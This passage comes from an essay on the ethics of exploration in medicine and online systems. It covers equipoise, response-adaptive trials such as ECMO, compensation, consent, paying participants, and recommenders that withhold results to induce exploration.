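The third premise may also overlook what people owe one another. Once a hospital has found a better treatment, a patient who tries another can have a lower chance of recovery than with that treatment, but a higher chance than if nobody had explored. It seems fair to ask this patient to contribute to the kind of learning that has already helped them.

The first patient has received nothing from earlier patients, so this argument does not apply to them. The last patient benefits from everything the hospital has learned but has no reason to contribute, because no later patient could benefit from the result.

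One reply is that nearly every patient benefits from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients. Doctors know that the standard treatment works for 50% of people only because earlier patients took it, perhaps when it looked worse than the treatment it replaced. The reply is weaker outside medicine. When a lender first makes test loans to people whom banks have always refused, those applicants have not benefited from earlier borrowers' loans, which led banks to avoid people like them.

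Even in medicine, this debt is unusual. The patient never asked for the benefit and can't return it to the people who provided it, so anything given back would go to strangers. Perhaps patients should give something back, but they could do that by letting researchers use their records. It doesn't follow that they must accept a worse treatment for a serious disease.

### Compensation

Later patients could also compensate earlier ones. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) argues that regulators should permit a risky but beneficial activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. One way to meet this condition is to pass some of the benefits to the people who would otherwise lose.

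Suppose a recovery is worth $100,000 to every patient. An early patient's loss of 2 percentage points is then worth $2,000. Compensating all 100 early patients would cost $200,000, or about $20 for each later patient. Each later patient gains 3.8 points, worth about $3,800, so they could pay the $20 and still be about $3,780 better off. The early patients' prospects, with the compensation included, would be worth as much as they were before the loss.

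Endörfer argues that payments of this kind are not enough. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. One policy pays each injured person $500,000, enough to make up for the harm. Another pays everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing more.

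Both policies are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist who assumes that people are risk-neutral has no reason to prefer the one that pays the injured. If the advance payment rises to $1, it becomes the better offer, yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that we owe him nothing more than that dollar. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualists can't explain why we owe compensation to the people actually harmed.

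A defender might say that we would have a duty to help Jeb anyway, as we would anyone with a severe injury. Endörfer replies that if this help is worth as much as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. But if the help is only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be.

Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would accept a large enough advance payment instead, and suggests $10,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten or so people whom debris is expected to injure would cost about $5 million. Whoever had to pay the difference might have a serious complaint. But people facing a one-in-a-million risk would probably accept a few dollars, so Endörfer could make the same argument with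 a much smaller sum.

In the hospital, an early patient who receives $2,000 and does not recover is in a position rather like Jeb's. But the hospital can't compensate only the people whom exploration harmed, because nobody can identify them. The doctors expect 52 of the 100 early patients not to recover. Somewhere between 6 and 46 of those would have recovered on the standard treatment, depending on how much overlap there is between the people each treatment works for. The hospital could pay $100,000 to each of the 52, although some of them would not have recovered on the standard treatment either. That would cost $5.2 million, or about $525 for each later patient, still much less than the $3,800 each of them gains.

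No payment can compensate a patient who dies. Endörfer accepts this, and thinks an activity that is almost certain to kill someone is acceptable only if forbidding it would lead to more harms of comparable seriousness. Exploration in treating a fatal disease can meet that condition, because later patients' lives are also at stake.

Compensation also does not justify every act whose harm it could make up for. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five chambers of a six-chamber gun, fires at a stranger's legs and then pays for the injury in full. People can reject a rule that permits this, however generous the payment, because the rule threatens their control over their own lives. A patient who would have refused the new treatment has a milder complaint of the same kind. Even if $2,000 fully makes up for the lower chance of recovery, the hospital made a decision that the patient may have had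 a right to make.

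## When medical uncertainty permits exploration

Doctors have a duty to give each patient the best treatment available, even if doing otherwise would help many later patients. Taken strictly, that duty forbids giving someone a 48% chance of recovery when a 50% chance is available. Yet doctors regularly enrol patients in randomised trials, and medical ethicists have argued since the 1970s about what justifies this. As a result, medicine has the most developed account of when exploration is acceptable.

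### From one doctor's uncertainty to disagreement among experts

*Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2017) states the duty as a rule against knowingly giving a person a treatment that is "known or credibly believed to be worse" than an available alternative. In 1974 Charles Fried proposed that trials could respect this rule by randomizing when a doctor has no idea which of two treatments is better, since the patient then loses nothing if a coin toss decides. Ethicists call this even uncertainty in one investigator's mind "theoretical equipoise."

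London gives three reasons why the standard does not work. It is too strict, as the dispute over high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer shows. Many doctors were convinced that this aggressive treatment was better, while others thought it more likely to do harm. If no doctor was undecided, nobody could have run a trial under this standard to settle the question. The standard is also fragile, because the first few results will lead a doctor to favor one treatment long before they would convince anyone else. And it permits pointless trials, since a doctor who already knows that two treatments are equally good is also indifferent between them.

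In 1987 Benjamin Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better, even if individual doctors have firm preferences. London turns the idea into a test: a treatment is acceptable for a patient if at least one group of informed experts would recommend it for that patient. If every treatment in a trial passes, researchers may assign them at random. If no reasonable group of experts would recommend a treatment, even a small chance of receiving it is unacceptable.

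The difference matters in the running example, where the new treatment has a 40% chance of being better. If every expert shares this belief, they all expect the new treatment to work for 48% of patients and the standard one for 50%, so none of them would prescribe the new one. If instead 40% of experts are sure the new treatment is better and the rest are sure it is worse, the average belief is the same, but the experts disagree about which treatment to prescribe, so there is clinical equipoise. Requiring clinical equipoise would therefore forbid the trial in the first case, even though the trial could be expected to produce roughly 370 extra recoveries.

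### How a trial changes the odds

In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers change the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in, usually so that more patients receive the treatment that is doing better. In a conventional trial, the odds stay fixed, usually at 50:50. Thompson's 1933 proposal was the earliest version of the adaptive method. Before the trial starts, researchers choose the rule for changing the odds. They often assign the first patients with equal odds, a phase called the burn-in. Then they calculate new odds from the results, apply them to the next group of patients, and repeat until the trial ends.

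Suppose a trial has given treatment A to ten patients and treatment B to ten others. Six patients recovered on A and four on B. If the researchers began by treating every success rate as equally likely, they should now think there is an 80% probability that A is better. Thompson sampling would therefore give the next patient an 80% chance of receiving A.

That is a large shift for a difference of two recoveries. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe a more cautious rule by the statisticians Thall and Wathen:

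$$\pi_A = \frac{p^c}{p^c + (1-p)^c}$$

Here *p* is the probability that A is better, and *π_A* is the next patient's chance of receiving it. Setting *c* to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and 0 gives an even split. With *c* at one half, the next patient has a 67% chance of receiving A. Thall and Wathen also suggested raising *c* gradually from near 0 to one half during the trial. In a trial of 200 patients, the 21st would then have only a 52% chance of receiving A. If later results favour B, the chance of receiving A falls.

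The method works only if outcomes arrive while patients are still enrolling. When the final outcome takes years, researchers can adapt to an early sign instead, such as whether a tumour has shrunk. Hey (2019) warns in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that the trial may give misleading results if the early sign predicts the final outcome poorly.

### The ECMO trial

The most famous trial to use response-adaptive randomisation put researchers off the method for about twenty years. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which takes over the work of the lungs by passing a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen. In the early 1980s the surgeon Robert Bartlett was getting impressive results using ECMO on newborns with severe breathing failure. But according to teaching slides from the NIH, paediatricians were reluctant to adopt it without convincing evidence from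 a randomised trial.

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, report a trial that used the randomised play-the-winner rule. Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, explain the rule using an urn like the one in the policing model, with balls for treatments instead of neighbourhoods. Each draw decides one patient's treatment. Researchers then add a ball for the same treatment if the patient does well, or for the other treatment if the patient does badly.

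The first infant received ECMO and survived, while the second received conventional treatment and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. Each of these outcomes added an ECMO ball to the urn. If the urn started with one ball for each treatment, the chance of receiving ECMO rose from 50% for the first infant to 67% for the second, 75% for the third and 92% for the twelfth.

Only one infant had received conventional treatment, and the trial's critics objected that this was no basis for a comparison. *Pediatric ECMO Research* records a further controversy over how the researchers obtained consent. The trial still gave some evidence that ECMO worked. Suppose ECMO made no difference, so the same 11 infants would have survived on either treatment. An urn that started with one ball of each kind would have assigned all 11 to ECMO only about 5% of the time. But that calculation depends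 entirely on the one infant who died. If that infant had received ECMO, the trial could have ended with nobody in the comparison group.

In a second trial, in Boston, researchers assigned infants 50:50 until four had died on one treatment, then gave every later infant the other, according to NIH slides. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that 19 of 20 infants survived on ECMO in the second phase. Ware concluded that ECMO increases survival, and later evidence supports this. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four trials in which 77% of infants survived with ECMO and 44% without it.

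The play-the-winner rule had protected the infants in the first trial by giving nearly all of them the better treatment. But the evidence was too weak to establish which treatment was better, and four more infants died on conventional treatment in the second trial. If the first trial had been larger, with more equal groups, as many infants might have died, but it could have convinced doctors sooner.

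The Boston results also show why a comparison group was worth having. From past records, the researchers had predicted that 85% of eligible infants would die on conventional treatment, but only 40% of those who received it did. Doctors who gave every infant ECMO and compared the results with those records would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

### Whether changing the odds ends equipoise

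Suppose researchers have moved the odds to 80:20 because the results favour treatment A, but the next patient may still receive B. The clinical researcher Scott Saxman argued that equipoise ends at this point, because the researchers are now assigning some patients, however few, to a treatment they have reason to think inferior. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who thought a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of assigning B must give the next patient A, "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

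Hey also argues that as long as experts are uncertain which arm is better, no patient gains or loses by being in one arm instead of another, so researchers should not tell patients that an adaptive trial is better for them. Together, these arguments seem to leave defenders of changing the odds without a justification. If the evidence is strong enough for the 80% chance of A to be a benefit, the patients who get B are worse off. If the evidence is weaker than that, researchers had no reason to change the odds for the patients' sake.

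Hey's claim is too strong, because experts can still disagree after the evidence has begun to favour one side. Someone with no earlier opinion who saw six recoveries out of ten on A and four out of ten on B would expect A to work for about 58% of patients and B for about 42%. That person would have good reason to want the 80% chance of getting A.

London replies that clinical equipoise does not require the odds to express a single decision-maker's beliefs, or those beliefs to be evenly balanced, as Saxman supposes. London asks us to imagine a health system in which well-informed doctors disagree and gradually change their minds. If 50 of 100 doctors prefer A and 50 prefer B, and ten move from B to A after the first results, a patient who sees one of them at random has a 60% chance of receiving A. A trial with odds of 60:40 gives its patients the same chance. Stopping the trial would not protect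 anybody from B, because 40 doctors would still prescribe it. It would also mean that nobody learned from the results.

The dispute revived in 2026 in the journal *Clinical Trials*. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) argued that researchers should have to justify their choice of a fixed or adaptive design on ethical grounds. The statistician Colin Begg replied that response-adaptive randomisation is "explicitly unethical". *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) answered that Begg's view of equipoise requires experts to be evenly divided, which they rarely are. On his view, it would be wrong to assign patients by chance to a treatment that 40% of experts prefer. But those experts may already prescribe it to their own patients. If it is ethical to give those patients the treatment with certainty, Baas and colleagues argue,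 it can't be unethical to give other patients some chance of receiving it.

This is a good answer to the claim that only 50:50 odds are fair, but it is less clear that it satisfies the doctor's duty to the patient. An expert in the minority prescribes the treatment believing it is best, while a doctor in the majority who enrols a patient in the trial expects that the patient may get something worse. London would reply that the rule requires that no participant receive less care than a competent doctor would have given them, whatever any one doctor believes. A patient who gets the minority's treatment meets that standard, because some competent doctors would have chosen it.

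Sim accepts that unequal odds are compatible with clinical equipoise but asks why researchers should then change them. If 50:50 and 80:20 are both acceptable, equipoise does not require moving from one to the other. London answers that the odds should follow the number of experts who still favour each treatment, so that patients have a better chance of receiving what turns out to be best. But the algorithms researchers use do not measure expert opinion. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling moves to 80:20 after 20 patients, when few experts would have changed their minds.

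London also considers an objection that the statistician Leonard Savage attributed to Woodbury. A patient can't tell which experts are right, so it seems reasonable to average their opinions. If 40% of experts are sure the new treatment works for 60% of patients, and the others are sure it works for 40%, the average is 48%, the same figure that rules out the trial when every expert believes it.

London replies that averaging experts' opinions can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better and an 80% chance that it is raining in Beijing, while another puts both chances at 20%. Neither thinks the weather has anything to do with the treatment. Someone who averages their opinions starts with a 50% probability that A is better, but must raise it to 68% after learning that it is raining. London adds that no expert has to adopt the average view,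 and that a profession in which everyone quickly agrees is more likely to settle on a false answer.

The Beijing example shows that simple averaging is a poor way to combine opinions, but not that a patient should ignore how many experts are on each side. The benefit of disagreement goes to medicine as a whole, so it gives the individual patient no reason to accept B. London also admits that somebody has to decide when a shrinking minority is no longer reasonable, but offers no rule for this. Clinical equipoise therefore protects patients from treatments that no competent doctor would choose, but it does not guarantee them the treatment with the best prospects.

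None of this makes fixed odds more ethical. Researchers who keep to 50:50 avoid the dilemma only by not looking at the results, and Berry considers this choice unethical in itself. In many trials, an independent committee examines the results at planned points and can recommend stopping. Begg thinks such trials are so common that a truly fixed design is a straw man. But Baas and colleagues cite a review that found only 74 group sequential trials, which have formal stopping rules of this kind, among 54,752 registered trials.

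### What changing the odds costs in evidence

A trial that protects its own patients can still lead to worse treatment for later patients if its results are unreliable. One measure of reliability is a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials in which one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. With equal groups, detecting that difference with 80% power requires 654 patients. The table shows how patients fared under four rules for assigning treatments.

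| Rule | Expected recoveries among 654 patients | Extra patients on the better treatment (range covering 95% of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 196 | 0 |
| A rule that limits failures while preserving power | 199 | 8 to 106 |
| Thompson sampling | 220 | −356 to 640 |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 229 | 654 |

Thompson sampling achieves 24 of the 33 possible extra recoveries. But in the unluckiest trials, it gives the worse treatment to at least 356 more people than the better one. The risk of a smaller imbalance is greater in a smaller trial. With 200 patients, Thompson sampling has a 14% chance of giving the worse treatment to over 20 more people than the better one, compared with 7% for tossing a coin for each patient. Several more cautious rules reduce that chance to about 1% or less, but they lead to only about one extra recovery.

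Lopsided groups also reduce power, because researchers learn little about a treatment that few patients receive. Williamson and colleagues simulated trials of 75 patients under the rule that maximises expected recoveries. The rule's power was below 30% in every case they tried, even when one treatment worked for 50% of patients and the other for 90%.

Equal groups are not always the most powerful choice either. If two treatments work for shares *p_A* and *p_B* of patients, the most powerful split gives treatment A to the share

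$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)} + \sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

If A works for 90% and B for 60%, only 38% of patients should receive A. Researchers learn most by giving the worse treatment to more people, because its results vary more. The second rule in the table instead finds the split with the fewest expected failures for a given level of power:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A}}{\sqrt{p_A} + \sqrt{p_B}}$$

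This rule gives A to 55% of patients. It never favours the worse treatment, and Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which such rules had as much power as equal groups, or slightly more. They object to critics who study Thompson-style rules and then condemn all response-adaptive randomisation.

When a rule does reduce power, researchers need a larger trial to compensate. Sim points out that more people may then receive the worse treatment, even though they are a smaller share of the total. For example, 300 people receive it in a trial that assigns it to half of 600 patients, but 350 receive it in an adaptive trial that needs 1,000 patients and assigns it to 35% of them.

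A second problem arises when patients' prospects change during the trial. Suppose that two treatments are equally good, and that 40% of the first 100 patients recover and 60% of the next 100, perhaps because the later patients are less ill. The researchers split the first hundred evenly. By luck A looks better, so they give it to 80 of the second hundred. The expected recovery rates are then

$$A: \frac{0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 80}{130} \approx 52\% \qquad B: \frac{0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 20}{70} \approx 46\%$$

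A appears better only because more of its patients arrived later. With equal groups throughout, both treatments would have an expected rate of 50%.

Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of 100-patient trials in which the treatments were equally good, but recovery rates rose by up to 24 percentage points during the trial. A rule that strongly favoured the leading treatment produced false positives in 5% of trials when there was no trend, and in almost 25% with the steepest one. With the rule that preserves power, the false positive rate stayed just above 5%. Researchers can correct the problem by comparing only patients who enrolled at about the same time, but they may then need more patients. Robertson and colleagues also note that a trend has to be large to cause serious problems, and that few researchers have measured how often such trends occur.

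### How many patients are still to come

Whether weaker evidence is acceptable depends on how many people will rely on it. Statisticians use the term "patient horizon" for everyone a trial's conclusions could affect, including its participants. Anscombe and Colton introduced the idea independently in the 1960s. Berry contrasts coronary artery disease with Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so almost everyone who could benefit from a trial is outside it. Tay–Sachs affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there, and a trial might include most of them.

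The running example shows how much this matters. The doctors give the new treatment to the first 25 or the first 100 patients, and adopt it only if more than half recover. Compared with never trying it, the expected change in recoveries is:

| Total number of patients, now and in future | Trial of 25 patients | Trial of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.6 more | 0.1 fewer |
| 10,000 | 245 more | 373 more |

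With 10,000 patients in total, the larger trial is clearly better. With 150, it enrolls most of the patients who could have benefited from its result, and does slightly worse than no trial. The smaller trial reaches the wrong conclusion more often, but leaves 125 patients to benefit when its conclusion is correct.

Berry thinks randomising patients would be unethical for a disease like Tay–Sachs, and that doctors should instead give each new therapy to whichever patients are available until the death rate shows that it is no improvement. This is reasonable when doctors know what will happen without the new therapy, as they do with a disease that is always fatal. Doctors in Boston thought they knew, but they expected more than twice as many deaths as occurred. For rare diseases with a less certain course, Berry's approach could lead doctors to adopt a useless treatment.

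Williamson and colleagues propose a compromise algorithm for small trials. For each patient, it works out which treatment would lead to the most recoveries over the rest of the trial, and assigns that treatment with 90% probability. It is also designed to give each treatment to at least 15% of patients. In simulations with 75 patients, it put up to 35 percentage points more of them on the better treatment than equal groups did, with only slightly less statistical power. But because of the 15% minimum, many of the patients who get the worse treatment do so near the end of the trial, when the evidence against it is strongest.

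Clinical equipoise limits which treatments researchers may assign, but it does not take into account the patient horizon, which helps them decide how to divide patients among those treatments. Robertson and colleagues find that trial designers almost never consider how common a disease is. Designers can't know the exact number of future patients, but a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish a disease with 150 patients from one with 10,000. The number can also be small for a common disease, for example in an epidemic that may end before many people benefit from a trial's results.

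### Recent trials and the rules for them

London notes that response-adaptive randomisation seems to work best in trials with more than two treatments, a shared comparison group and outcomes that appear fairly soon. Researchers can then assign fewer patients to a disappointing treatment without dropping it. London cites the design of endTB, a tuberculosis trial, as an example, and Baas and colleagues also use endTB to illustrate the method. The trial's results, published in 2025, concern oral drug combinations for tuberculosis that resists rifampin, a standard antibiotic, but still responds to fluoroquinolones, another group of antibiotics.

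Having several treatments does not guarantee that adaptive rules will do better than equal groups. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of five-treatment trials in which common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal groups to identify the superior treatments, and others in which different rules did better than equal groups. Response-adaptive trials remain uncommon. *A burn-in(g) question* refers to a public list of 30 from the past hundred years, ten of which were confirmatory, meaning large, late-stage tests of whether a treatment works.

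Regulators allow the method under certain conditions. In 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards for drug regulators, published E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, for consultation. It was still a draft in August 2026, when Baas and colleagues discussed it. They report that E20 defines an adaptive trial much as American and European regulators already do: researchers may change the design in response to the data, but only in ways they specified in advance. A trial that changes patients' odds of receiving each treatment by a fixed formula meets this definition. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance also covers using simulations to plan such trials. For example, researchers can simulate many trials of equally good treatments to check how often their design would wrongly find a difference.

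Once a trial is under way, the committee that monitors patients' safety can intervene if they are in danger. But Baas and colleagues argue that it should not otherwise override the algorithm, because improvised changes can make the results impossible to interpret. Researchers therefore have to decide before the first patient enrols how strong the evidence against a treatment must be for them to stop assigning it.

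## Consent, payment and withheld information

Most people would accept that a patient may take a less promising treatment for other people's sake if the patient agrees. But that agreement means little unless the patient understands what they are agreeing to and can refuse.

### What a person would need to be told

A patient deciding whether to let a bandit algorithm choose their treatment would need to know that they can decline, and that the algorithm may pick a treatment partly to learn how well it works, even when another looks better. Most patients would also want to know their chance of getting each treatment and how well each has worked so far.

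In a trial with fixed odds, researchers can state on the consent form that everyone has a 50% chance of each treatment. In an adaptive trial the odds change as results come in, so no single figure stays correct. Researchers could tell each patient the current odds, but under Thompson sampling the patient could then work out which treatment was ahead. In the earlier trial of 20 patients, if the next patient learned that they had an 80% chance of receiving treatment A, they would know that A was 80% likely to be better. A patient who was free to choose would then ask for A, and if everyone did so the trial would become greedy.

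Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) write in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* that informed consent requires researchers to reveal some information about a trial. As far as Mansour et al. know, it does not require researchers to reveal the results so far. Revealing them could bias patients and doctors towards the treatment that is ahead.

Patients can still consent to the rule that sets their odds of getting each treatment. Researchers could explain on the consent form that the odds will move towards whichever treatment is doing better, and that nobody's chance of either treatment will fall below 15%. This is weaker than ordinary consent, because the patient gives up the right to know something that might change their mind. A UCB rule doesn't randomise, so a patient who gets the new treatment was certain to get it, perhaps because doctors knew so little about it. To be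 honest with patients, researchers would have to disclose this on the form.

### Experiments on people who never agreed

Online companies rarely ask for this kind of consent. In an A/B test, a company shows each user one of two versions of a product at random. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies treat accepting the terms of service as consent to research, although the terms are long and hard to read. Unlike universities, companies do not have to put experiments on people through an ethics board.

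Ethics boards do not always require consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of Covid vaccine advertisements in six countries, which university researchers ran on Meta's A/B testing system. The researchers did not seek consent, and their ethics board approved this because the researchers saw only totals, not data on individuals. Limiting the data to totals protects users' privacy, but it does not address the concern of someone who objects to being part of an experiment.

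Bird and colleagues argued in 2016 that experiments run by autonomous systems carry risks of their own, and that some common safeguards may not work on them. Advance review, for example, might fail because a board normally approves a plan that states how many people will get each option, whereas a bandit algorithm decides this during the experiment. The board could instead approve limits, such as which options the algorithm may try and how much worse than the best option they may appear.

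Polonioli and colleagues describe two earlier proposals for governing online experiments. Grimmelmann (2015) wanted to rely on existing safeguards, including ethics boards, academic journals and the Common Rule, which governs research on people in the United States. Benbunan-Fich (2017) proposed a code of conduct, a consent tool similar to websites' cookie notices, and an independent board to hear users' complaints. Polonioli and colleagues offer four principles from medical ethics (autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good) and a list of questions for companies to ask about each test.

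A cookie-style notice would probably do little, since many people click through those without reading them. The questions are useful only if a company is willing to act on the answers. An independent board would at least give users someone other than the company to complain to.

### The A/B illusion

Some of the anger about these experiments may rest on a mistake. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer describes a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of a similar age were saving. The executive could send everyone the old letter, or everyone the new one, on a hunch. Sending each letter to half the staff to learn which works better should be no more objectionable, yet people tend to see only the test as an experiment on them, which Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

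In 2019, Meyer and other researchers reported evidence from 16 studies with 5,873 participants that people may object more to a randomized comparison of two policies than to either policy alone. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director put them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one policy or the other. Participants rated the random comparison as less appropriate than either policy alone.

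In 2023 Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis repeated one of the original experiments and found the same effect. They also ran six modified versions, got largely negative results, and concluded that the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the new versions changed too many things at once. For example, participants rated several hospitals on six measures instead of judging one doctor's decision. Some of those measures still showed the effect. The original finding therefore seems sound, but nobody knows how widely it applies.

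*Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* reports surveys in which patients were more willing to receive an experimental treatment without consent outside a study than in a randomised trial, although a reviewed trial gives them more protection.

Even if the illusion is common, it does not explain every objection to exploration. Meyer's argument applies when it would be acceptable to give everyone either option. In the running example, doctors could not defend giving everyone the new treatment because they expect it to do slightly worse, so a patient who objects to getting it in a test is not inconsistent. The argument works better when two options are tied, or when experts disagree about which is better.

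Meyer also limits the argument to low-risk tests that asking for consent would spoil and whose results will help people like those tested. The employees in the example will receive another letter next year, so they could benefit from the results themselves, but a patient who needs treatment only once could not. Meyer has also supported having people outside the project review an experiment in advance, and telling participants about it afterwards.

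### When governments may experiment without consent

Governments routinely impose untested policies. MacKay and Chakrabarti, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, argue that governments may therefore test some policies without asking each person. Consent protects people's right to run their own lives, but that right doesn't include a personal veto over tax rates or class sizes. A government may experiment without consent if it has legitimate authority over the policy and can collect the data without violating anyone's rights. They add that, in practice, it should still ask for consent whenever practicable. They also allow minor violations of rights when consent is impracticable and the expected benefit is large enough.

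Tennessee's class-size experiment, which began in 1985, meets their conditions. Schools volunteered, but most parents and teachers had no individual say in whether a child joined a class of 13–17 pupils or a regular one. The state legislature, which had authorised the study, could have set class sizes anyway. In 2011 a pilot in Massachusetts gave 7,500 randomly chosen households on food benefits an extra 30 cents for every dollar they spent on certain fruit and vegetables. The pilot did not ask for volunteers, which might have attracted people who already wanted to eat better. Finland made its basic-income experiment compulsory for a similar reason, while Ontario's basic-income experiment enrolled only people who agreed.

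MacKay and Chakrabarti are less sure about a 1997 trial in Pakistan, in which researchers sprayed insecticide inside homes to prevent malaria. The researchers had consent from village elders but not from individual residents. People have strong rights over who enters their homes, and the government's involvement may not have been enough to override those rights.

One objection is that such experiments use present residents for the benefit of future ones. MacKay and Chakrabarti reply that governments may do this in other ways, such as by taxing carbon. But a carbon tax applies the same rule to everyone, whereas an experiment singles out some people at random. To keep the experiment fair, they require reasonable disagreement among experts about whether each policy in it is better or worse than the one residents are entitled to. This condition would stop a government from using a bandit algorithm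 to give people a policy that all experts thought inferior.

They also suggest that an agency without the power to adopt a policy probably lacks the power to test it. An agency that lets an algorithm vary people's benefits would then need the authority to adopt every variation the algorithm might try.

### Paying people to explore

A shop or a navigation app can't assign users to an option, and users have little reason to try one that looks worse. Frazier and colleagues (2014) proposed paying them to try it. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) describes that scheme and extends it to users who differ in how much they value money.

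Everyone can see the results so far. Let *m(a)* be the expected reward of arm *a* on that evidence, and let *r* be the value of a dollar to a particular person, measured in the same units as the reward. To persuade that person to choose arm *a*, the payment must be at least

$$\frac{\max_b m(b) - m(a)}{r}$$

If a recovery is again worth $100,000 to a patient, then *r* is 0.00001 and the payment for taking the new treatment is $2,000. To limit spending, Frazier's scheme pays for exploration only at randomly chosen times and otherwise lets people take whichever option looks best.

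If one patient would accept $2,000 to take a treatment with worse prospects, a patient for whom a dollar is worth twice as much would accept $1,000, while a rich patient might want $10,000. A hospital that wanted to explore as cheaply as possible would therefore recruit poor patients. Han and colleagues show that knowing more about how people value money can only improve the results the scheme can guarantee, and note that an online retailer could partly infer how customers value money from their searches and purchases. But a payment tailored to each person can be just enough to make up for the worse prospects, leaving the person no better off. If everyone is offered $2,000, the poorer patient comes out $1,000 ahead, but the rich patient still refuses.

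Payment may still be acceptable, since a poor patient who takes the $2,000 prefers it to the lost two percentage points, and a ban would remove that choice. A stronger objection is that the hospital can pay poor people less to risk their health just because they need the money more. The hospital could offer everyone $10,000 and choose at random from those who accept. Paying 100 patients that much would cost $1 million, or about $100 for each of the 9,900 later patients, who each gain about $3,800 from the trial.

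Mansour and colleagues also object on scientific grounds that people who respond to payment may differ from those who will later use the treatment. They add that money does not fully make up for a bad medical outcome, which is also a problem for compensation after harm.

### Recommending without showing the results

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) showed that a recommender can get people to explore without paying them, by withholding earlier results. If everyone saw all the results, they would collectively follow the greedy rule, like shoppers who read reviews.

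This method fails in the running example because patients already know that the standard treatment works for 50% of people and nobody has tried the new one, so the hospital has no results to hide. Slivkins (2024) proves in *Exploration and Persuasion* that a recommendation can persuade people to try the less promising arm only if results from the more promising arm could make that arm look worse.

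Suppose instead that patients know only that the standard treatment works for either 45% or 55% of people, with equal probability. They expect it to work for 50%, which is still more than the new treatment's 48%. The hospital has treated enough people to know the true rate, but keeps it secret. It announces that if the rate is 45%, it will recommend the new treatment to everyone. If the rate is 55%, it will recommend the new treatment to each patient with 40% probability and the standard one otherwise.

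A patient who hears "take the new treatment" can work out how well the standard one probably works:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 45\% + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 55\%}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 47.9\%$$

This is slightly less than 48%, so the patient follows the recommendation. If the hospital had shown its results, the patient would have refused the new treatment whenever the standard one worked for 55%, and nobody would have learned whether the new one worked for 60%. The hospital could raise the 40% to just under 43%, but above that, a patient who knew the rule would do better to ignore the recommendation.

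Kremer and colleagues mainly studied two options whose results never vary. Mansour and colleagues extended the method to variable results and more options by hiding each exploratory recommendation among many that reflect the best evidence. The extended method's regret grows about as slowly as that of the best ordinary bandit algorithms, but the need to persuade people can add a lot of regret if an option looks unpromising.

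The method also depends on keeping the results secret. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives the example of a driver who hears a traffic report on the radio and ignores the app's suggestion. In one of the paper's models, each person has a 50% chance of privately seeing all the earlier results, and the recommender can't tell who has. If the first option has done well, no recommendation to try the second can suit everyone. Messages other than simple recommendations can solve this problem in some cases, but not all.

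### Whether a public policy makes the recommendation honest

A patient who understands the hospital's rule is not deceived. They know that when the hospital recommends the new treatment, there is a 2 in 7 chance that it has evidence that the standard one is better. Mansour and colleagues go further and describe such a recommendation as a guarantee of fairness, since nobody can expect to do worse by following it than by ignoring it.

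That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Before knowing what the hospital will recommend, a patient can expect the following chance of recovery:

| What the hospital does | Patient's chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| Gives no information | 50% |
| Follows the secretive rule | 50.1% |
| Shows its results | 51.5% |

The patient gains almost nothing from the hospital's knowledge, because the hospital uses nearly all of it to persuade patients to explore. When the standard treatment works for 55% of patients, the hospital knows that a patient who takes the new one gives up seven percentage points in the chance of success. If we judge advice by what the doctor knows, the advice to take the new treatment is bad, even though the patient had good reason to follow it.

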